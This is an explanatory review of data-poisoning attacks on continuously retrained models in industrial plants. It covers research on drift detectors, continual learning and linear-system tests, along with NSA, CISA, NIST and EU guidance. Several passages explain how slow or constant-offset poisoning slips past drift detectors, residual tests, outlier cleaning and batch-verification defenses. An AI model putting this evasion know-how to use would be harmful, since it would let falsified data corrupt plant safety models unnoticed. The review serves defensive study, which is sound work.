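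## Telling poisoning from normal change in the data, 2020 to 2026

Poisoned data can look like the normal changes that a retraining loop is meant to follow. Drift detectors compare recent data with older data and signal when a model needs updating. They measure how much the data have changed but do not identify the cause.

### Drift detectors that try to ignore an attacker

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), Korycki and Krawczyk distinguished valid drift, which is real change, from adversarial drift, which an attacker causes. They argued that existing detectors confuse the two. An attacker could use this to make a system adapt to false data or to slow its adaptation to a real change. Outlier filters may remove scattered false records but are unlikely to remove a group that resembles a new operating condition.

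Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input, much as an autoencoder does. It tracks the trend in the reproduction error over small batches and signals drift when the trend changes. One addition limits the influence of extreme records on each update, and another switches off inputs that look like noise.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, including readings from sensors in an Intel laboratory. No recordings of real adversarial drift existed, so they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the records or inserted between 10 and 100 groups of 250 false records. With enough false groups, the models that relied on the standard detectors did worse than random guessing. The model paired with the new detector did not lose accuracy sharply, and the new detector ranked first on every stream.

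The size of its advantage is unclear because the summary score is hard to interpret. The published formula measures a loss, so lower values should be better, but the tables treat higher values as better. The accuracy results still support the ranking.

The design also assumes that false records are a small minority. In the tests with false groups, even 100 groups made up at most 2.5% of a stream, but the assumption would fail if an attacker falsified a sensor continuously.

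### Changes that a drift detector cannot see

Most drift detectors compare a recent window of data with an older one. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved that, given unlimited data, such a detector misses a change if and only if the two windows have the same overall distribution in every comparison it makes. This blind spot depends on the choice of windows but, like that of the grid's residual test, not on the alarm threshold.

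| Older data used for comparison | Changes the detector misses |
|---|---|
| The window just before the recent one | Patterns that repeat exactly once per window length |
| A fixed window from the start | Later patterns that repeat once per recent window and match the starting window on average |
| All data so far | Changes within the starting period, if later data stay constant at that period's average |

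In 500 simulated runs of each case, the results matched these predictions with one exception.

Engineers can use the blind spot to ignore changes they expect. On pressure data from a water network, a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends. With one-week windows, it ignored the weekly cycle and mainly detected a leak. It would also miss false readings that followed the same weekly cycle. Combining detectors with different windows helps, because a change then goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

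Slow changes are a separate problem because real data are limited and noisy. Suppose a tank's reported level rises by 0.1 centimeters a day. The averages of two adjacent one-week windows always differ by 0.7 centimeters, which may be too little to notice. If the detector instead compares each week with a fixed window from the first week, the difference reaches 6.3 centimeters by the tenth week. A fixed window therefore makes slow poisoning easier to see, but it also makes the detector react to wear and seasons.

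### Checking the training data of a linear model

If engineers know how a plant works, they can also check whether its training data are physically consistent. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied the linear model described earlier,

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

where x is the state, u the control commands and w the random disturbances. Engineers estimate A and B by least squares from recorded states and commands. If an attacker changes those records by Δx and Δu, the disturbance appears to be

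wₖ + Δxₖ₊₁ − AΔxₖ − BΔuₖ

The true A and B can still explain the poisoned data if the plant could plausibly have had these disturbances. If engineers set no limit on the disturbances, they can never rule out the true model, but many false models will also fit the data.

The formula also implies that false readings can make successive residuals depend on each other, which a correlation test can detect. In a tank, each level reading marks the end of one time step and the start of the next. If a single reading is 2 centimeters too high, the calculated change in level is 2 centimeters too high for the first step and 2 centimeters too low for the next.

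Russo proved that an attack independent of the disturbances cannot reduce the expected sum of squared residuals. Engineers who know the plant's normal noise level can therefore test whether the residuals have become too large. In simulations, this test easily detected some attacks that changed the data only slightly.

A third test checks whether the recorded commands help predict the state. Russo replaced the commands in a simulated record with unrelated random ones that had the same statistics, so the false commands looked normal on their own. As the record grew longer, the estimated effect of the false commands approached zero. With 1,000 samples, the test statistic was about 233 for the true record and 0.15 for the false one. A value near 1 means the commands explain no more than chance.

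Some errors pass these tests. If a tank's level sensor always reads 2 centimeters low, the errors at the start and end of each step cancel, so the residuals stay the same and the estimated dynamics remain correct.

An error in scale does more harm. The sensor in the earlier example, which understates every change by 2%, makes the estimated area of the tank's base about 2% too large. It also shrinks the random disturbances in the record by 2%, so the squared residuals fall by about 4%. Russo's proof does not cover this case because the false readings depend on the disturbances. A test for residuals that are too small could detect the fall, but only with an accurate estimate of the noise level and about 5,000 independent readings. Re-estimating the noise level at each retraining would remove the evidence.

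Russo also considered an attacker who has the whole dataset and adjusts the false values to fit it. In a simulation with 500 samples, these changes distorted the model, but the tests showed nothing unusual. Russo suggested watermarking or encryption as defenses and left models that retrain continuously to future work.

### Which attacks a continual learner can withstand

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, took up that case. In continual learning, a model learns from one batch of data after another, usually without access to the earlier batches. Hu and Duan studied regularization-based methods, which fit each new batch but penalize large changes to the model. When the model is a single number, the update is

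wₜ = cₜwₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)yₜ

where wₜ₋₁ is the old model, yₜ is the value in the new batch, and cₜ is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 protects the old model, and a weight near 0 lets it follow the new data.

One scheme classifies attacks by frequency, size and shift. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total number of batches, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number. Its size is unbounded if the permitted average squared change per poisoned batch grows at least as fast as the number of batches. An attack is shifted if the false changes push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average to zero.

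A defense succeeds in this theory if the model's error approaches zero as batches accumulate.

| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | The error can approach zero |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | The error can approach zero |

The method in the last row, by Hu and Duan, makes the model less sensitive to the features an attacker would target. False changes that average to zero slow learning but do not pull the model toward a particular wrong answer. The proof that this method learns faster than an earlier one covers only a special linear case.

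### Why a constant error defeats the learner

The proof for the first row uses the one-number model and an attacker who adds the same amount, Δ, to every batch. If the model's initial error is m₀, its average error after T batches is

Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(m₀ − Δ)

If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the model settles at the truth plus Δ. Otherwise, it never fully loses its initial error, even without an attack.

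Suppose the true level is 100, the model starts at 90, poisoning makes every batch 2 too low, and each update gives the model's previous estimate a weight of 0.9. After 50 batches, the average error is −2.04, compared with −0.05 for unpoisoned data.

According to Hu and Duan, the result occurs because this kind of attack is statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change. In this example, a more sophisticated learner would do no better with the same data, because a true level of 100 measured by a sensor that reads 2 too low produces the same readings as a true level of 98 measured by an accurate sensor.

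The proof for frequent, unbounded attacks without a shift depends on averaging. The average of T equally noisy batches has at least 1/T of the variance of one batch. If the attacker increases the variance of each batch in proportion to T, the average stays noisy however many batches it includes. This case matters less in a plant, where a simple range check would catch increasingly variable readings.

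The theorem establishes that hard cases exist for regularization-based methods, not that every frequent, shifted attack succeeds against every learner. The definition of "frequent" includes an attack on one batch in ten, but the proof uses a case in which every batch is poisoned. If only a tenth of the batches were false and the true value stayed constant, a learner that stored a value from each batch and took the median might do well. The proof applies more directly to a plant with a steadily falsified sensor, because every new batch is then false.

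### Comparing two updates to find rare attacks

When attacks are rare, most batches are clean, so a defender can look for one that differs from its neighbors. Rejecting every batch that changes the model a lot could also discard clean batches that correct distortions from earlier attacks.

The model in the table starts at the true value, 100, after an honest batch that left it unchanged. Each update weights the old model and the new batch equally, and the defender discards nothing.

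| Batch | Value in batch | Model afterwards | Change in model | Gap from previous batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 80 | 90 | −10 | 20 |
| False | 80 | 85 | −5 | 0 |
| Honest | 100 | 92.5 | +7.5 | 20 |
| Honest | 100 | 96.25 | +3.75 | 0 |

The first honest batch changes the model more than the second false one does, so a limit of 6 on the change would reject the honest batch and accept the false one.

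Hu and Duan's method, called task-to-task verification, combines two successive changes in the model to cancel the influence of earlier batches. In the one-number example, twice the latest change minus the previous change gives the difference between the last two batches. For the first honest batch, this is 2 × 7.5 − (−5) = 20. The full method uses matrices to make a similar comparison for the features that two batches share.

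A large gap does not show which of the two batches is false, so the method restores the model from before both updates. This also discards some genuine data.

Hu and Duan proved that the model's expected squared error is then at most a constant multiple of K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T is the total number of batches. If the number of poisoned batches doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many batches in total. The proof assumes a linear model, sufficiently varied data and an attacker who changes only the values the model tries to predict. It also assumes that the correct model never changes, which excludes the normal drift that makes poisoning hard to identify in a plant.

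A lasting change could pass this check after one alarm. Suppose a sensor starts reading 20 too low and stays there. The first false batch disagrees with the last correct one, so the method discards both. As written, Hu and Duan's algorithm then provisionally accepts the next batch and compares it with the one after that. Those two agree, so the model begins to learn the new level. The model should adapt this way when a large new customer joins a power grid, but not when a sensor is giving false readings.

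### Tests on poisoned learners

Hu and Duan tested their method on two image sets, each divided into 100 batches, of which 10 were poisoned. The method detected all 10 poisoned batches in both tests. On one image set, accuracy stayed fairly stable during the attacks even without the defense, so an operator who watched only accuracy could have missed the attacks.

They also tested a learner that stores examples from earlier batches and mixes them with new data. It withstood rare attacks better than an undefended regularization-based learner, because the clean old examples counteracted the poisoned new ones. It did much worse when attacks were frequent.

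Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that one poisoned batch can damage both what a model has already learned and what it learns later. Their attacker saw only that batch and had no access to the model. In one test with six batches of images, corrupting all the images in the fourth reduced final accuracy from 48.8% to 39.1%. When the model trained on all the data at once, the same corruption hardly affected its accuracy on the other images.

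They also point out that engineers commonly set aside part of each new batch to check the updated model. If the batch is poisoned, so is the part set aside, and the model can appear to work well. A plant that tests its detector on readings from the same day as its training data has the same problem.

Pawlak and colleagues proposed measuring how much each batch changes the network's internal activity and undoing the update if the change is too large. They set the limit using an early batch they assumed was clean. The method caught 80% of attacks that corrupted a whole batch and 60% of those that corrupted half the image categories.

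The method's overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first test and 86.2% in the second, but 92% of the batches were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. These figures imply that about half of the alarms in the first test were false, and more than two thirds in the second, so a plant that relied on this method would discard a lot of clean data.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, examined whether drift alarms coincide with poisoning. They trained five kinds of continuously updated classifier on network traffic from internet-connected devices, with false labels or added noise in none, 40% or all of the training records. One classifier had 13 drift alarms with clean data, 13 when 40% of the labels were false and 10 when all were. Another had no alarms with clean data and 24 when 40% of the records contained added noise, but only one of the 24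 coincided with a poisoned record.

When the researchers used false labels, no drift alarm coincided with a poisoned record. This is odd because when they changed every training label, any alarm during training should have coincided with a poisoned record. The alarms may have come from a different part of the data, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence about whether drift detectors react to poisoning. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a drift alarm does not prove an attack.

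The study also tested adversarial training, which adds deliberately corrupted examples to the training data. It raised one classifier's F1 score from 0.049 to 0.904 when all the labels were false, but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.124 when the data were clean. Several classifiers scored exactly the same as a model that assigns every record to the most common category, so they may have learned little even before the attack. The study used one dataset and did not repeat its runs.

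*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found in tests on malware classifiers that adding more poisoned samples sometimes made an attack less successful against drift detectors based on autoencoders.

None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments used readings from an industrial plant. Image batches and device traffic lack the physical relations between instruments that a plant's detector can check.

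### How this differs from undetectable errors on the grid

Hu and Duan's first impossibility result and the 2009 grid result have the same basis. The false data match what an uncompromised system would produce if the grid were in a different state or, in continual learning, if a different model were correct.

On the grid, the matrix H determines which sets of readings can occur together, and false readings do not change it. A continual learner has no such fixed reference. It accepts data based on its current model and its designers' assumptions about which changes could be genuine. If the correct value could be any number, as in Hu and Duan's proof, then any constant error is consistent with those assumptions.

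To leave the grid's residuals unchanged, an attacker must know the relevant part of H and falsify every meter that would respond to the false state. Hu and Duan allow their attacker to know the model and the data, but the attack in their proof uses neither and only requires falsifying every batch by the same amount.

That is partly because the example has no redundancy. One sensor supplies all the information about one unknown, much like a critical measurement on the grid, and taking more readings from that sensor does not help. In a plant with several related instruments, the attacker would also have to keep the instruments' readings consistent with one another. The proof therefore does not show that one false sensor can defeat any retrained model.

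The two results also differ in what the operator can see. False data that fit H exactly cause no extra alarms. A sudden false change in a learner's data may be obvious, as in the example where a reading falls by 20, but the operator can't tell from the data whether an attack caused it. A sufficiently slow change may not be noticeable.

The grid result holds exactly for a single set of readings and for errors of any size. Hu and Duan's result applies as the number of batches grows, and in their proof the lasting error equals the amount the attacker adds. Limiting how far each reading can plausibly be wrong would therefore limit the damage in that example. But the error outlasts the attack because the learner carries its old model forward. With a weight of 0.9 on the old model, halving the error takes about seven clean batches. A grid estimate that uses only current readings recovers as soon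 as those readings are clean.

Independent information helps in both cases. Protecting enough meters on the grid can rule out undetectable errors. In the one-number example, one trustworthy measurement of the level would distinguish a true change from a false sensor reading, if the learner treated that measurement as more reliable than the other readings.

Retraining can also weaken protection that a fixed model provides. In the 300-bus grid described earlier, the 1,122 readings can vary in 1,122 independent ways. About 300 of these match a change in the grid's state, so the residual test cannot detect them. The other 822 leave a residual, although it may be too small to trigger an alarm. If engineers replaced H with a model learned from the same readings, an attacker who kept the false data below the alarm threshold might gradually train the model to accept some of those 822 as well.

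## Guidance and safeguards for retraining data, 2023 to 2026

When poisoned readings look exactly like genuine ones, no analysis of the readings can separate them, so a plant has to rely on how it handles its data and models. In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published joint guidelines on developing AI systems securely. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning and reviews research on defenses. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the data used in AI systems of every kind. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published principles specifically for industrial plants, but these mention data poisoning only briefly.

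Operators are free to ignore all of this advice, and none of the three documents reports how many follow it.

### Slow changes and sudden ones

The NSA advises operators to use the speed of a change to distinguish drift from poisoning. It considers gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want large effects quickly.

This is probably true of most cases, since wear and seasons affect every plant and attackers affect few. But it is a poor rule for screening training data, because an attacker can poison the data slowly, as in the Boiling Frog experiments on network traffic. Legitimate changes can also be sudden, as when the large new customer joined the Norwegian grid.

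NSA also recommends cleaning the data before every round of training, using software that removes statistically unusual values. This would remove crude falsehoods but miss stealthy readings, which are not statistically unusual. NIST reports the same weakness in research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. In that research, cleaning works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and less well when the poisoning is stealthy.

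One early cleaning method in NIST's review trains several models on different parts of the data and uses their votes to decide which records to discard. Suppose a plant divides a 180-day window into 18 ten-day periods and trains one model on each. If a sensor has given false readings for the last 60 days, 12 of the 18 models were trained only on clean data and could outvote the others. After 90 days of false readings, the vote could be tied. Drift makes the vote less reliable because models trained on older data may also reject clean new readings.

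Other defenses depend on how much of the data is false. NIST cites an autoencoder-based intrusion detector whose designers assumed that malicious records made up less than 2% of the training data. If a sensor were falsified continuously, its false readings would exceed 2% of a 180-day window on the fourth day.

### Records of where data came from

The NSA recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. People can add entries to this record but not change old ones. For each dataset, software calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single value. Whoever produces the data signs the original version, and anyone who later revises it signs the revision. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator should stop the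 training and audit the whole database.

These measures work well against an intruder who alters records in the historian. They also help with mistakes, such as a careless merge of two exports, because staff can see who combined the files and when. A good record would also mark which values are measurements and which are a model's estimates.

Records are also useful after an attack. If they link each model to its training data and each reading to its sensor, staff who discover a false sensor can find every model that was trained on its readings. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, which starts from an attack on the finished model and traces it back to the training data that caused it.

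A signature shows only that nobody has changed a reading since it was signed. If the historian signs the readings, an intruder on the network between the sensor and the historian can alter them before they are signed. Signing inside the sensor would close that gap, but a sensor with a false calibration would still produce false readings with valid signatures. NSA's advice concerns whole datasets, and signing every reading at its source would be difficult in many plants. CISA notes that many plants rely on older equipment that lacks standardized data formats and computing.

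NSA accepts that operators may need to delete old material from an append-only database. A plant that retrains on a sliding window should be cautious about deleting old readings. They no longer affect the model once they leave the window, but staff may need them to rebuild a clean version of it.

### Independent sensors

CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. Where AI changes the control logic, CISA suggests using readings from alternative sensors as one way to decide when a person should step in.

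The same checks could screen training data. They address the hardest case, a constant error that is consistent with the rest of the model's data. Suppose a tank's level sensor reads 2 centimeters low, and a worker compares it once a week with a glass gauge on the side of the tank. If each comparison has a random error of about 1 centimeter, a single comparison is weak evidence. The average of four has a standard error of 0.5 centimeters, so after a month the discrepancy would be four times the standard error.

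A slow, manual measurement can therefore be enough if the attacker cannot reach it and staff trust it more than the sensor. Protected meters serve the same purpose on the power grid. A weekly check would miss an error that appeared only at certain times, such as when the pump was running, so checks should cover different operating conditions.

### Delay before training

NSA discusses delay only for data collected from the web. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month, and an attacker who knows the schedule can make false edits just before the snapshot, leaving editors no time to correct them. One analysis found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. NSA suggests freezing edits until reviewers have checked them, so an attacker must keep control of the data longer. It acknowledges that this depends on reviewers recognizing malicious edits, and that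 they may miss subtle ones.

The same limit applies in a plant, where a week's delay keeps false readings out of the model only if someone discovers them within the week. The delay is most useful when new evidence arrives in the meantime, such as a maintenance report, a recalibration or customers' bills. A utility that bills monthly would need to wait more than a month to compare its meters with the bills.

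Waiting also slows adaptation. The Norwegian forecasting system took 10 to 12 days to learn the new customer's losses, and waiting another week would probably have made that 17 to 19 days.

### A fixed test set

NSA considers it necessary to verify and validate a model each time new data enter it, and recommends keeping training and evaluation data separate. CISA recommends testing updated models in simulation before deployment. But Pawlak and colleagues pointed out that the same false sensor may have corrupted both the training and evaluation data if they come from the same days. A safer test set would come from a period the operator has good reason to trust and stay the same from one update to the next.

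The test set also needs to contain attacks, because a test on normal readings alone would miss the poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues demonstrated. NIST classifies the poisoning of industrial detectors that retrain on plant data as an availability attack, which makes a model generally useless. NIST says such attacks are usually detectable because standard performance measures fall sharply, but this does not fit the attack by Kravchik and colleagues.

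Even when a test set includes attacks, the average detection rate can hide damage from poisoning. If a detector caught all 36 attacks in the SWaT recordings and poisoning then caused it to miss one, its detection rate would fall from 100% to 97%, which an engineer might accept as ordinary variation. Checking whether the detector still catches each attack it caught before would reveal the loss, but only for attacks in the test set or close variants of them.

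Drift gradually makes a fixed test set less useful. As the plant ages, a model retrained on clean data will do worse on old readings, much as a poisoned one would. Engineers can add new test data, but they need independent evidence that the new readings are correct.

### Approval by a person

For AI systems that only give recommendations, CISA advises operators to use the same change-management process they use for other equipment. It urges more caution with systems that directly influence control, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

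For retraining, this would mean that someone approves a new model before it goes into service. The reviewer can use knowledge that isn't in the data. If retraining has increased the estimated area of a tank's base by 2%, an engineer can ask whether anyone has altered the tank. A reviewer can examine far less in a neural network because its parameters seldom correspond to anything physical. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be good enough for industrial plants.

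Frequent approval also takes time. A system that retrains nightly would need 365 approvals a year, mostly for harmless updates. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and that heavy reliance on automation can erode their skills. A plant might do better to automate routine checks and ask a person to decide only when an update fails one, although a gradual enough attack might pass them all.

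### Returning to an earlier model

CISA recommends maintaining a "known good state" so that operators know when to restore a system from backup. It also recommends setting thresholds for switching from AI to conventional automation or manual control.

Returning to an earlier model requires knowing when the poisoning began. If a plant retrains every night and keeps the last 30 models, but discovers the false readings 60 days after they began, all 30 may be contaminated. Staff also need to remove the false readings from the training data, or the next night's training will bring the error back. The restored model will not account for any real drift since it was trained, so it may raise more false alarms until it catches up.

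Switching to a system without AI avoids the need to find a clean model, as long as the plant has kept that system working and its staff can still use it. According to Georgia Tech, Saman Zonouz similarly wants a power grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails, because he does not expect anyone to build an AI system that never fails. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems.

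### Evidence for the safeguards

Much of the official advice is based on judgment. Researchers have tested some similar measures, but usually outside industry or with models that did not retrain.

| Safeguard | Relevant evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Records and signatures | Cryptography reliably exposes changes made after signing | Readings that were already false when signed |
| Independent sensors | Mathematical proofs for power grids and linear plants | The proofs assume a known, fixed model |
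| Delay | Recommendations by Kloft and Laskov and, for web data, by NSA | These are recommendations, not test results |
| Fixed test set | Nelson's spam-filter experiments | Little protection for a single targeted e-mail |
| Human approval | The Norwegian utility's records | One accidental error, which staff took months to notice |
| Return to an earlier model | Experiments on images by Hu and Duan and by Pawlak and colleagues | No data from industrial plants |

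Independent sensors are the best-supported safeguard because they do not depend on the attacker making a noticeable change. There is least support for human approval, since the only relevant record describes a failure.

Kravchik and colleagues tested lower alarm thresholds, longer windows and paired detectors as defenses for retrained industrial detectors. Only the pairing resembles the official advice. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models, since false data may mislead some of them and leave the majority accurate.

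### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of this advice into legal duties. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that keep learning after they enter service. Their developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article does not prescribe particular safeguards, such as a delay or a fixed test set.

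High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The rules for them were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI in certain regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards. According to CISA, a related problem is that international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing.

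Many models that retrain on plant data may fall outside these rules. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Systems intended only for purposes such as performance optimization or service efficiency do not have a safety function under the regulation. A program that adjusts cooling equipment to save energy would probably not qualify as a safety component unless its failure could be dangerous. The preamble to the original act also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, which could exempt some attack detectors.

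Systems already in service on December 2, 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. Retraining changes a model's learned parameters but not necessarily its design, so a detector installed in 2027 might keep retraining for years without having to meet Article 15.

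The Cyber Resilience Act is the European Union's general cybersecurity law for digital products. A system that meets the Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the system's declaration of conformity covers the same points.

In the United States, even basic security rules for water utilities have met resistance. Sam Sabin of Axios reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) that the Environmental Protection Agency tried to impose some under President Biden, then withdrew them after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

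### Real cases of falsified readings

The best-known case of falsified plant readings is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz by changing how they ran, and replayed recordings of normal readings so that operators would not notice. The deception targeted people and conventional control equipment, but a model later trained on the replayed readings would have learned nothing about how the centrifuges were running during the attack.

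People have also falsified electricity readings for money. In 2010, the FBI warned that people in Puerto Rico had altered smart meters to reduce customers' bills. Until a utility discovers such a fraud, the false readings can contaminate its theft detector's training data, as Takiddin and colleagues simulated.

### Real cases of poisoning

NIST lists three documented cases of poisoning, none of which involved an industrial model. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to try to make Gmail's spam filter accept malicious messages. In the third case, someone tried to make VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, misclassify one type of ransomware by submitting many similar samples of it.

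All three systems kept learning after release, as continuously retrained systems do. They also accepted data from the public, so the attackers did not have to break in. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. In a plant, that would usually mean gaining access to a sensor, a network or the historian.

NIST's March 2025 list contains no industrial case, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A successful stealthy attack on a plant would be unlikely to be listed, because it would cause few extra alarms and staff who eventually found the false readings might blame a faulty meter.

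### The break-ins of 2026

Recent attacks show that intruders can reach industrial equipment, but that does not mean they falsified its data. In August 2026, Sabin described a series of attacks on US water systems that affected water pressure in some towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cited a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, causing a four-day shutdown that did not affect the country's wider power supply. Sabin mentioned no falsified sensor readings or poisoned models in either case, although key details of the British attack were still unknown.

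US officials warned that the hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure. Experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and skill needed to understand specialized equipment and exploit existing weaknesses. This makes the well-informed attackers assumed in the poisoning studies somewhat more plausible. But breaking into a controller is much easier than predicting how a whole plant will respond to false readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues found that they had to make such predictions when they attacked a simulated plant that reacts to those readings.
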